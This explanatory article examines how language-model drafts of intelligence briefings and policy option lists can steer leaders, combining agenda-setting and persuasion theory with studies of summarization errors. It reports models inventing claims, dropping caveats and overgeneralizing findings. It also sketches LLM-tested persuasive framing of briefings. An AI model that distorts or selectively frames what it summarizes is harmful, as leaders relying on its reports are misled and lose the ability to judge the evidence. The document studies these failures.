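# How AI-written briefings and option lists shape leaders' strategic choices

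## What a leader's briefing is and how AI came to write parts of it

A briefing is a short document or talk for a leader about what has happened and what it means. An option list is a set of courses of action the leader could take, usually with arguments for and against each. Presidents, ministers and commanders rely on both to decide much of foreign and security policy, because they have no time to read the underlying evidence and seldom work out the alternatives themselves. People, working alone or in committees, used to select the facts and write the options. Language models now do part of this work. They are AI systems that are trained on text and write summaries, arguments and answers on request.

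Leaders have to take much of what they read on trust, because they delegate too much to check all of it. In *ai and expertise*, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst writing as Martin describes intelligence as a service to which leaders delegate "their senses and sense-making", because it can look where they cannot and interpret what it finds.

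### From raw report to decision

Suppose a foreign navy closes a strait overnight. Raw reports arrive first: a satellite photograph, an intercepted radio order, an embassy cable, a call from a shipping company. There may be hundreds, and some will contradict others. Analysts condense them into a summary of what happened. An assessment then explains what the events mean, with some degree of confidence. It might conclude that the navy is probably exercising and will probably reopen the strait within three days. Other officials then write the option list (protest, send escorts, reroute the ships, wait) and attach a recommendation. The leader decides, often by picking from the list. Material is dropped at every step, and the leader, who has only two pages, cannot see what the earlier drafters left out.

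The President's Daily Brief, or PDB, covers the first half of this chain for the U.S. president. It is a classified digest of reporting and analysis on threats and trouble spots. The CIA produced a prototype for John F. Kennedy in 1961, and the brief took its present name under Lyndon Johnson in 1964, according to The Cipher Brief's *The President's Daily Brief*. Johnson wanted a single page to read in bed in the evening. The vice president, the national security advisor and the secretaries of state and defense also use the brief.

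Senior officials have sought control over how the PDB is produced and who reads it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, oversees and presents the document, while CIA officers write much of the analysis. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, decided to move the brief's assembly out of CIA headquarters, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Gabbard moves production of President’s Daily Brief from CIA* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report that also describes this division of labor. Lillis, Atwood and Cohen (2025) found in *Trump administration has tightly restricted access to president’s daily intelligence brief* that the White House chief of staff first approved each reader personally and that Gabbard then took over the task. Gabbard resigned in June 2026. The present director, Jay Clayton, also took on the White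 House's AI portfolio in October, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026), so the official whose office leads the PDB now also leads on AI policy.

The second half of the chain has its own document, the options memo. Formats vary, but a typical memo runs to a few pages. It opens with the issue for decision and a little background, sets out perhaps three courses of action with the case for and against each, records which departments favor which, and closes with a recommendation and a line where the President marks approval or refusal. By long convention, US intelligence analysts leave policy to others and do not help write the memo. Its drafters work in the departments and on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes officials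 at the deputy and assistant secretary level as the people who "tee up" the options that a President must settle. It also recalls that Richard Nixon paid little attention to the daily brief, and that the assessments he received came from the analysts his adviser Henry Kissinger had on the council staff rather than from the CIA.

The process was not neutral before AI, which matters when comparing machine drafts with human ones. Heritage, which wants to scrap the PDB, complains that analysts compete for space in it because placement counts toward promotion, and that politically inconvenient warnings seldom reach the final text. Its account is partisan and blames a left-wing outlook among analysts, but people with the opposite grievance also complain of missing warnings. *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, cites two former officials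 and a current one who said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. If both accounts are even partly right, human drafters already leave things out for reasons that a reader of the finished briefing would not guess.

### How a language model drafts such a text

The model is given a set of documents, which a person pastes in or a search program fetches, and instructions such as "summarize these cables in one page for the secretary and give three options". It processes both as one long sequence of words and word fragments, and calculates how probable each possible next word or fragment is. The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A one-page summary takes several hundred such rounds.

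In symbols, the model draws each new word w_t from a probability distribution P(w_t | I, D, w_1, …, w_(t−1)), where I is the instructions, D is the documents, and w_1, …, w_(t−1) are the words written so far. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer adjusts the model on a vast body of text until its predictions are good.

The model writes new text instead of copying extracts, so it produces accurate and distorted accounts of a cable in the same way, and the two look alike on the page. The draft also depends heavily on the instructions. A request for three options will normally produce three, whether the situation offers two sensible ones or seven. Material from the model's training can get mixed in with material from the documents, and the wording does not show which is which.

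Developers try to limit that last problem by having the system fetch relevant documents first and base its answer on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. How much this helps depends on the quality of the documents. The Pentagon advertised this feature when it introduced Google's Gemini to its staff. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, some service members objected that the tool drew by default on stored Google search results, which could contaminate the answer.

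Finally, the amount of human involvement varies. An analyst may write the text and use the model only to tighten sentences. The model may write a first draft that an analyst then reworks line by line, or just skims and forwards. Or the system may send out its text without anyone reviewing or editing it. Officials and journalists tend to call all of these "AI-generated", which causes much of the confusion about how far governments have gone in using AI.

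### How far this had gone by late 2026

Intelligence agencies first used AI in the early steps of the chain. By 2024 the CIA was using it to sort, translate and transcribe incoming material (Aspen Institute, 2024). The agency also had a platform, OSIRIS, in which language models summarize open sources and answer analysts' questions about them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial imagery, went further. Freedberg reported in June 2025 that it was issuing AI-made products routinely enough to need a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (for geospatial intelligence). The NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the label meant that no human hands had touched the product, and that commanders, "the Secretary and the President" should know this.

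On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told a conference in Washington that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much humans were involved. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that it was written without human involvement, and Politico called it autonomous in an article that Simple News Channel (2026) reposted. The event's host was the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. Its own summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, uses the much weaker term "AI-assisted". All three are paraphrases of Ellis, and the CIA has not made public the report's subject, length or readers. The milestone is real in some form, but "without humans" is the strongest reading of what he said. The report was a first for the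 CIA but, given NGA's practice a year earlier, not for US intelligence.

Ellis's other announcements were plans. He said the agency would have AI "co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms "within the next couple of years." Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying that such a tool "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own.

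His distinction between basic tasks and thinking is less clear than it sounds. Key judgments are the short statements at the start of an assessment that give its conclusions and how sure the analysts are of them. Hurried readers start there and may read no further. A tool that drafts these statements is working on the most consequential lines in the document, even if an analyst approves every one.

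GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models, is a much larger and more mundane deployment. It opened in December 2025 with Gemini and has since added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reported one million users after two months. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, put the department's AI users at 1.5 million in May, up from roughly 80,000 a year earlier. In September, Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quoted a senior official who said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million were using generative AI "pretty much every day". A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another official. The portal cannot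 have had more users in one week than in total, so one of the two numbers is out of date or counts something different.

Either way, the figure is a count of people and gives little idea of what they wrote. OpenAI listed summaries of policy documents, internal reports and help with planning among its intended uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. BGR describes users who praised the portal for memos, slides and award packages. Unlike award packages, memos may reach a secretary. The clearest sign that such text goes to political readers is Pentagon officials' boast that staff had used AI to generate reports to Congress, recorded by Hale (2026) in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*.

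As of September 2026, GenAI.mil ran on the department's unclassified network. Versions for secret and top-secret networks had been promised but were not yet available, so the portal could not have drawn on the classified material in a PDB. Other military chatbots could use classified information, as TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* shows when it relays the story of a false report on a Chinese ship.

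US officials have not said whether AI drafted any sentence in the PDB, or whether a President has chosen from an option list that AI helped write. The closest thing to confirmation is a 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, which says that some AI-generated products go to senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement". That passage is about imagery, so it may refer only to NGA's labeled products.

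It is also hard to trace from outside how written intelligence reaches the President. Donald Trump attended only 12 presentations of the PDB between his inauguration and early May 2025, and the White House responded that his national security aides keep him informed. If an aide reads an AI-drafted summary and passes on the gist in conversation, nothing marks it as coming from AI. AI text may therefore reach heads of government without any public record, but it can't be assumed that it already does so routinely.

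### The case for using it

Supporters of AI summaries point first to the volume of data. NGA says it receives more than human analysts can process, and one of its senior data officers called adoption "imperative" given what adversaries are doing. Supporters argue that without a machine summary there would often be none, because no one would have looked at the intercept or the image. This is a serious argument, and it is strongest for the earliest steps, sorting and translating.

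The other argument for AI is speed. The Cipher Brief essay describes a hypothetical ambassador who has 30 minutes before meeting a foreign counterpart and uses the time to query a current threat picture, test an assumption against other scenarios and get a validated assessment. Smith reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wants AI in military systems so that people can "be faster" and "make better decisions". Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, goes beyond efficiency in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warning that without change the intelligence agencies may be obsolete before they notice.

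These people think waiting has drawbacks too. In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe says, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," and adds that no such approach exists. A June 2026 White House memorandum also pressed the national security agencies to move faster on AI, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

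Faster drafting does not speed up the whole process by the same amount. The Cipher Brief essay, which favors adoption, notes that an analyst may now get machine-made correlations in seconds but still wait hours or days for other agencies to comment, for someone to validate the sources, and for approval to publish. These delays can be a nuisance, but they are also when other people review the draft. Supporters publicly cite volume, speed and the number of users, but not measurements of whether the resulting briefings were more accurate or the decisions better.

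A leader who doubts a briefing and has a week to decide can send it back, ask a rival agency for its view, or have someone read the original cables. In an emergency there is no time for this, so the leader uses whatever draft exists. When a language model has written part of that draft, what can go wrong at each step from raw report to decision, and what might go better than before?

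## Why drafting the options gives power over the choice

A briefing can be accurate in every sentence and still give its writer much of the control over the decision. Decades before language models existed, economists and political scientists worked out how much drafters gain from this control, and most of their reasoning also applies when the drafter is an AI.

### A list the leader can only accept or refuse

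The basic theory comes from local school budgets. In many American districts, a board or superintendent proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies what happens when one body, the "agenda setter", has a monopoly on proposals. If residents vote no, they get the budget the law sets for that case, which may be last year's spending or nothing, rather than the one they would have liked best. For a leader with an option list, the equivalent of this fallback budget is the outcome of doing nothing.

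In the closed strait example, every possible response can be placed on a scale of restriction from 0 to 100, where 0 leaves the country's ships free to sail and 100 bans them from the whole region. The leader wants 40 and the drafter wants 80. The leader cannot amend the drafter's proposal. Without an order, the result will be 10, because a few shipowners will stay away anyway.

Suppose the leader cares only about how far the result is from 40. Doing nothing misses by 30 points, so the leader will accept any proposal that misses by 30 or less, which means anything from 10 up to 70. The drafter knows this and proposes 70. In general, if the leader's ideal is L and the do-nothing outcome q lies below it, the highest acceptable proposal is L + (L − q), or 2L − q. (The theory assumes that the leader says yes when two results are equally good. A nervous drafter would propose 69.)

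At 70, the leader is exactly as badly off as with no action. The drafter is now 10 points from the goal instead of 70.

Now suppose the crisis worsens. Insurers promise to cover any loss, so without an order every ship will sail, and the do-nothing outcome falls to 0. The leader will now accept anything up to 80, so the drafter gets 80, even though the leader's wishes have not changed and the drafter has no better argument.

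| Do-nothing outcome | What the leader accepts | What the drafter proposes | Result if the leader can amend freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 to 70 | 70 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 to 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 40 | only 40 | 40 | 40 |

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, even though the right size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. For the same reason, they doubted a plan to make US federal agencies justify their budgets from zero every five years. When nobody wants to lose a service, the threat of a zero budget strengthens the agency that writes the proposal.

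A longer list doesn't by itself help the leader. If the drafter offers 70, 85 and 100, the leader still chooses 70.

The theory assumes a single vote, no uncertainty, a setter who knows what the voters want, and a fallback that the setter cannot alter. These are strong assumptions, and relaxing them changes the result, though not always in the same direction. Suppose the drafter thinks the leader's ideal is equally likely to be 40 or 30. A leader who wants 30 refuses anything above 50. Proposing 70 then risks a refusal and a result of 10, so the drafter does better on average with a safe 50. Uncertainty about what the leader wants therefore restrains the drafter. Repeated dealings might also do so, since a leader can refuse today to get a better list tomorrow. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) extended the theory to uncertain turnout and to a series of votes.

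The assumption about the fallback, meaning what happens if the leader does nothing, matters most for briefings. The law sets the fallback in a school district, but nobody sets it in a crisis, and the leader learns what it is from the same document that proposes the action. If the drafter writes that doing nothing leads to 0 when it leads to 10, a leader whose ideal is 40 accepts 80. That is 40 points from the ideal, while doing nothing would have left the leader only 30 points away.

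Oregon's school budget votes tested this theory with real money. Before 1987, many districts had a very low fallback budget, often zero, if voters rejected the proposed one. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The theory predicts this effect, although two of its inventors ran the test, and school voters are very different from heads of government.

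### What changes when the leader can amend

Unlike a voter in a school referendum, a president can change the proposal, for example by striking out 70 and writing 40. If making that change has no downside for the president, the drafter's advantage disappears. A rival proposal can also remove the advantage. In Romer and Rosenthal's account, open competition between proposers normally leads to the level that the middle voter likes best, which is part of the case for a second drafter.

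The drafter can still keep the matter off the leader's desk. Suppose the outcome will be 60 if nothing is done. The drafter wants 80 but knows that the leader, if asked, will write in 40. So the drafter sends no memo, and the outcome stays at 60. Scholars of legislatures call this gatekeeping. A review of option lists would miss it, because the drafter never wrote one.

Amending a proposal also usually causes delay, because someone has to work out the new option, check it with the lawyers and find the ships for it while the crisis goes on. If the leader in the example counts the delay as a loss of 10 points, then 40 after a delay is worth no more than 50 at once, so the drafter can propose 50 and expect a yes. If the loss is 20 points, the drafter gets 60. At 30, the right to amend is worth nothing, and the drafter can propose 70 again. An emergency usually makes delay more harmful and the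 do-nothing outcome worse, so a leader loses both protections when they matter most.

In the 1980s the political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic", from a Greek root for choosing, to name the art of winning by arranging the situation in which others choose. Unlike rhetoric, which changes what people want, heresthetic leaves their wants alone and changes the order of the questions, the alternatives on offer or the considerations that count. Riker's cases involve votes and coalitions, but some of the technique also works on a single reader. The drafter of a memo on the strait might ask first whether the country must respond tonight and only then which response to make. A leader who says yes to the first question has ruled out waiting before seeing the drawbacks of the other options. Or the drafter might add a consideration, such as what allies will think of a country that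 keeps its ships in port. The leader's ideal of 40 came from weighing trade against safety. Adding alliances may move it to 20, even though the drafter has made no false claim and the leader's values haven't changed.

### Advice from someone with an interest

The leader also depends on the drafter for the facts. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard theory of advice from people with a stake in the decision. In their model, an adviser knows something the leader does not, the two want slightly different things, and the leader cannot check what the adviser says.

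Suppose the right level of restriction, from 0 to 100, depends on the other navy's intentions. Only the adviser knows those intentions, and every level seems equally likely to the leader. The leader wants to choose the right level, but the adviser always wants one 10 points higher. If the leader believed the adviser's figures, the adviser would add 10 to each. The leader would learn to subtract 10, the adviser would add more, and soon the leader could learn nothing from an exact figure.

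Vague categories can still be credible. If the adviser's and leader's interests differ by 10 points, the adviser can credibly convey only whether the true level is below or above 30. If the adviser says "minor", the leader assumes a level between 0 and 30 and chooses the middle, 15. If the adviser says "serious", the leader assumes 30 to 100 and chooses 65. The adviser has no reason to cheat only if the border is at 30. When the true level is exactly 30, the adviser wants the leader to choose 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65. If the gap in interests shrinks to 5 points, three categories become possible. At 25 points or more, the adviser can't convey anything, and the leader might as well choose 50 without asking.

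Vague wording in a briefing may therefore be as precise as the relationship between adviser and leader allows, rather than a sign of bad style. If so, ordering the adviser to be more precise would produce untrustworthy figures. The vagueness also hurts the adviser, who would often prefer the leader to know the truth but has no way to be believed.

### Selective reporting without a false word

In 2011, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow got a very different result by changing one assumption. In their model, the adviser commits to a rule for what to report before learning the facts, and the leader knows the rule. Their example was a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate in order to persuade a judge, but the same numbers apply equally well to a crisis.

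The leader thinks there is a 30% chance that the ships are in danger and will act only if the chance is at least 50%. The drafter wants the leader to act as often as possible. If the leader gets no further information, they never act. If the drafter reports fully and honestly, the leader acts in the 30% of cases where the danger is real.

So the drafter sets a standing rule to forward a warning whenever anyone sights a warship near the route. There is always a sighting when the danger is real, but exercises and routine patrols also lead to sightings in three out of seven harmless crises. In 100 such crises, the leader therefore receives 30 warnings from the 30 dangerous ones and another 30 from the 70 harmless ones. Since half the warnings are about real danger, each one raises the leader's estimate to exactly 50%, and the leader acts on all 60. The rate of action has doubled from 30% to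 60%, even though every reported ship was really there.

The leader knows the reporting rule and draws the correct conclusion from each warning. The leader's estimates must therefore average the original 30% (60 cases at 50% and 40 cases at 0%), so no rule can get the leader to act in more than 60% of cases. But the reporting does not improve the leader's decisions, because acting on the 60 warnings gives the right decision in 70 cases out of 100, the same as never acting.

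*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to this theory. The drafter first picks a wording, which does not depend on the facts of the case but shifts what the reader believes at the start. The drafter then applies a reporting rule as before. Suppose a background paragraph about the other navy's "pattern of aggression" raises the leader's starting estimate of danger from 30% to 40%, while the true rate stays at 30%. The drafter can then issue warnings in two thirds of the harmless cases instead of three sevenths. The leader acts about 77 times in 100 and believes that half of the warnings are real, when only 39% are. The leader is right in about 53 cases out of 100, which is worse than ignoring the briefing. Selective reporting alone could not make the briefing worse than useless to a leader who knew the rule and reasoned correctly.

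According to Dütting and colleagues, it is hard to find the best wording for a fixed reporting rule, partly because a small misjudgment of its effect can leave the reader just short of acting, at 49% for example. A drafter who can adjust the wording and the rule together has more room for error. In an advertising trial, Dütting and colleagues also used language models to estimate how a slogan would change a customer's beliefs and to search for better slogans. Their results on how well the models estimate beliefs are preliminary, and findings about customers choosing clothes may not apply to ministers. Still, a staff member who wants a particular decision could use the same method on a briefing, testing many versions of a paragraph on a simulated reader before showing one to the real reader.

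### Advisers in the archives

Theories of this kind assume a drafter with an aim and a leader who calculates. Declassified records give some idea of how advisers influence presidents in practice. A group of political scientists collected the records of 2,685 foreign policy meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and split them into about 104,500 contributions by 1,134 speakers. They then matched each speaker's biography with surveys of similar officials to estimate how hawkish the speaker was, meaning how ready to see threats and to favor force.

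In a sample of the meetings, about one in three of the presidents' contributions sought information or advice. Hawkish advisers talked more about threats and violence and less about diplomacy, and they recommended force more often. The records contain 950 decisions about adversaries, 702 hostile and 248 cooperative. With advisers weighted by how much they spoke, the predicted number of hostile decisions at a meeting was more than three times as high for the most hawkish set of advisers as for the least hawkish. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent effect, but this finding is weak because the data cover only eight presidents.

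Presidents choose whom to appoint and invite, so hawkish advice might just reflect what a president already wanted. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared meetings within the same administration, and found that hawkishness varied much more within administrations than between them. The pattern also held in crises. The finding is still a correlation, it compares two extremes, and it covers only what people said in meetings. The researchers note that advisers may owe part of their influence to setting the agenda and lining up support before the meeting, which is when the option list gets written.

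Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, used 5,404 texts from 61 Cold War crises to study what difference an adviser's post makes. Schub found little sign that diplomats argue for diplomacy and the Pentagon for force, as is usually assumed. Civilian defense officials took the more aggressive position in 30% of the crises and State Department officials in 25%, with no real difference in the rest.

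The post did affect how sure the advisers sounded. About 5.6% of the words in the State Department's advice expressed uncertainty, against 5.0% for other agencies, a relative gap of 12% with a margin of error almost as large. When State talked about politics and the military side talked about military matters, the gap grew to 38%. Schub's main explanation is that the subjects differ. Satellite images can show how many tanks a country has but not its government's resolve or support at home, so people who report on politics have more to be unsure about. He argues that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the White House limited advice from the agencies best placed to judge Iraqi politics, and that President George W. Bush went to war with a mistaken picture of what would follow.

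Neither study tests the agenda-setter theory directly, because neither measures the do-nothing outcome or compares the listed options with those left out. Schub's result does weaken the common assumption that a drafter's influence comes from wanting a particular outcome. The officials he studied changed how certain the advice sounded just by reporting on what they knew. A leader who heard only from the Pentagon would have felt more certain than the evidence justified, even if nobody intended it.

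### The strike videos

A recent case of selection involved no reported use of AI. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, NBC News reported that US military officials were making a daily video for President Trump, usually about two minutes long, of the biggest and most successful strikes of the previous 48 hours. One official described it as clips of "stuff blowing up", which Mediaite quoted in the title of its article, *Trump Gets Daily Video War Briefings of ‘Stuff Blowing Up’*. NBC cited three current officials and one former official, all unnamed.

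The clips were presumably all genuine, but a reel of ten successful strikes looks the same whether the military carried out 12 that day or 200, and it doesn't show what Iran did in return. According to Mint's *Trump’s war briefings feature daily video clips of US military strikes*, officials said that the information reaching Trump overall had comparatively little detail on Iranian actions, and that he asked aides why the press did not report the successes he was seeing. An Israeli account of the NBC story, Kikar HaShabbat's *דברים שמתפוצצים* ("Things that explode"), adds that Trump reportedly learned from the media, not from his staff, that American refueling planes had been hit in Saudi Arabia.

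The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the suggestion that Trump was poorly informed "absolutely false" and said that he asks everyone in the room for their opinion. The officials agreed that he had other sources, including senior advisers, foreign leaders and the news. None of the accounts links the videos to a particular decision, so they are evidence that material was selected for the president and that this affected his impressions, but not that it affected the war.

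How staff chose the clips is more telling than the clips themselves. One official told NBC that briefings about US victories got better feedback from Trump's aides, and that "we can't tell him every single thing that happens." All staff have to leave things out, and they learn from the reactions they get what to omit. This can produce a reporting rule much like the one in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory without anyone designing it. A leader who knows the rule can allow for it, but Trump's reported puzzlement at the press coverage suggests that he took the clips as a fair sample of the war.

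### Who holds the power when a language model drafts

In the agenda-setter example, the leader compares 70 with doing nothing, and that comparison is the same whether the 70 came from a calculating official or from a program that tends to propose 70 in every crisis. A language model's regular errors can therefore act as an agenda even if the model has no aim of its own, because they push policy in the same direction each time. Random errors matter less, since they make some drafts too strict and others too lax.

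A language model's bias can be easier to correct for than a scheming adviser's. If the leader starts to subtract 10 points from the adviser's estimates, the adviser adds more, which is why Crawford and Sobel's leader ends up with vague categories. A language model with a steady 10-point bias and no stake in the outcome will not add more in response, so staff can allow for the bias if they can measure it. They would have to measure it on the kind of question the leader faces, and again whenever the developer changes the model.

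At least three parties share the drafter's power, so it is wrong to say that "the AI" set the agenda.

The developer influences which options the model tends to suggest, how firmly it words a warning, and what it presents as the sensible middle course. Developers adjust their models partly on people's ratings of sample answers, so if the raters prefer confident or agreeable text, the model's briefings can become more confident or agreeable too. This influence is probably weak in any single memo, because clear instructions can override many of a model's habits. But it is the same in every department that uses the model, including departments that used to write separate drafts and argue with each other.

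The staff member who writes the instructions has the most direct control over the list. Asking for "three options short of force" excludes part of the scale before the model writes anything, and asking for "options that show resolve" excludes another part. If the office saves the instruction and uses it for every briefing, it has a reporting rule that is fixed in advance and applied the same way each time, which human advisers seldom manage. Kamenica and Gentzkow had to assume such a commitment. In their theory the leader also knows the rule, but a minister with a two-page memo will probably never see the instruction behind it.

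Whoever picks the documents controls what the model can report. This may be an analyst who pastes in a dozen cables, or an engineer who years earlier set up the search program that fetches them. Schub's findings suggest that a model given only military reporting may well produce a more certain-sounding summary than one also given embassy cables, because military sources express less doubt. The choice of documents can also make doing nothing look better or worse, for example by including or leaving out the one report that the other navy will be gone by Thursday.

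Suppose an AI model drafts a memo for a leader on a crisis in a strait. An analyst gives it the naval reports because they are the newest, the model has a standing instruction to offer options that show resolve, and it tends to present the middle option as the balanced one. The memo recommends escorts. The analyst never considered escorts, whoever wrote the instruction had a different crisis in mind, and the model's developer has never heard of the strait. If a person had drafted the memo, the leader could at least ask them why waiting was not on the list. Here, none of the three people involved can explain the recommendation, though each can honestly account for their own small decision.

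Language models could also weaken the drafter's hold over the choice. That hold depended on how much effort it took the leader to amend the list, and a model can write up a fourth option in a minute. If that cut the effort of amending from 30 points to 5, the drafter's best proposal would fall from 70 to 45. But a model helps only to the extent that writing was the obstacle. If the leader's preferred course needs two frigates that are three days away, writing it up does not move the ships, and the drafter has already settled the matter by leaving it off Monday's list.

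## What language models lose and change when they summarize

Even if the analyst picked the right three hundred cables and wrote a fair instruction, a summary will omit or change some of their content. Most of these differences are harmless, but a few would change what a leader concludes. Language models produce several kinds of these more serious differences, some of them more often than human writers do.

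Suppose an embassy near the closed strait sends a short cable. Two harbor officials have told the embassy they expect the navy to leave by Thursday, though neither has seen an order. The embassy's naval attaché disagrees because he has watched the ships load supplies for a longer stay.

### Invented content and omissions

A model might summarize this cable by writing that the navy has announced it will depart on Thursday, even though nobody announced anything. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. They arise because the model writes likely words instead of copying the source, and news reports often mention an announcement along with a departure date.

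The best systems now seldom invent a main conclusion. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven AI systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. They scored each main conclusion from 1 to 5 by how far it went beyond the documents the report cited, with 5 for the worst distortions, including pure invention. The five commercial systems, among them two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, received a 5 on fewer than 2% of their conclusions on each of four sets of research questions. QUEST, an open system, reached 7% on one set. Even at a rate of 1%, a briefing book with 100 conclusions would contain about one that distorted. The scoring also covered only conclusions, so it would miss a wrong name or date in the supporting detail.

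*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher hallucination rate of 57.33%. That rate comes from asking small, older models whether news items from after their training were true, not from checking their summaries.

An omission is a relevant fact, caveat or dissent that is in the sources but not in the summary. If the model reports what the two officials expect but leaves out that neither has seen an order, the leader will be more confident about Thursday than the embassy is, even though every statement in the summary is true. The immediate cause is lack of space, which forces the model to drop most of the material. Caveats are easy to drop because the summary stays on topic without them.

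*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) measured which details disappear first when AI agents retell a story. The researchers wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 items in it, such as names, sums, percentages, quotations and hedges. They gave the story to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to pass on the important parts to another AI agent, which did the same, and so on. The city's name always survived. Half of the hedges disappeared after one retelling, and percentages and quotations didn't last much longer. One hedge was a councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase", the kind of remark a mayor would want to hear before approving the plan.

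Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. If a summary says that the navy announced something, a reader who doubts it can check the cable and strike the sentence if the announcement isn't there. To find a missing caveat, the reader has to go through the sources, which is the work the leader wanted to avoid. If a page makes 20 statements based on 300 cables, a checker can find the invented ones by looking up those 20 statements, but has to read all 300 cables to find what was left out.

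An invented claim is also easier to catch than a missing caveat, because it may conflict with something the leader already knows or with another agency's briefing. Checking citations does little to reveal the omission, since the cited cable does contain the officials' prediction. Singha Roy and colleagues addressed this by having one program search all the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion and a second program search them for evidence that contradicted or limited it. Few offices would do this by hand for a two-page memo.

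### Claims that are broader than the evidence

"Local officials expect the navy to leave by Thursday" turns the two people in the cable into officials in general, though it looks like a fair summary. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) counted changes of this kind in 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarized 100 full medical articles.

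They looked for three changes. The first is dropping the number or group to which a result applied, as with the harbor officials. The second is moving a result from the past tense to the present, so that a finding about one group of patients reads as a general truth. The third is turning a description into a recommendation. One original reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks, in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. Its summary left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and made a much broader claim about safety than anything in the original's conclusion.

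Summaries from six of the ten models contained such broad conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts did. Peters and Chin-Yee's main measure of overgeneralization is the percentage of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the percentage of abstracts that already had one. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, so its overgeneralization rate was 45%. For the three worst models, ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek, the rate ranged from 26 to 73%, depending on the model and the instruction. Summaries from Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect.

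Experts had already summarized the same 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, so the models could be compared with human writers. The human summaries were about as careful as the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were much more likely to overgeneralize than the human ones, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

Peters and Chin-Yee describe this odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which is loose because odds are not percentages. If 20 of 100 human summaries contained a broad conclusion, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21, which corresponds to about 55 of 100 model summaries. That would still be a large difference, at nearly three times as many.

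When Peters and Chin-Yee added the sentence "do not introduce any inaccuracies" to some requests, the odds that a summary drew an overly broad conclusion almost doubled (odds ratio 1.90). The table gives the net overgeneralization for the 100 medical abstracts.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 60% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 67% |
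| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 4% |

Nobody knows why. Peters and Chin-Yee compare it to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this explanation. Turning off most of the randomness in how a model picks its words worked better than the request, lowering the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

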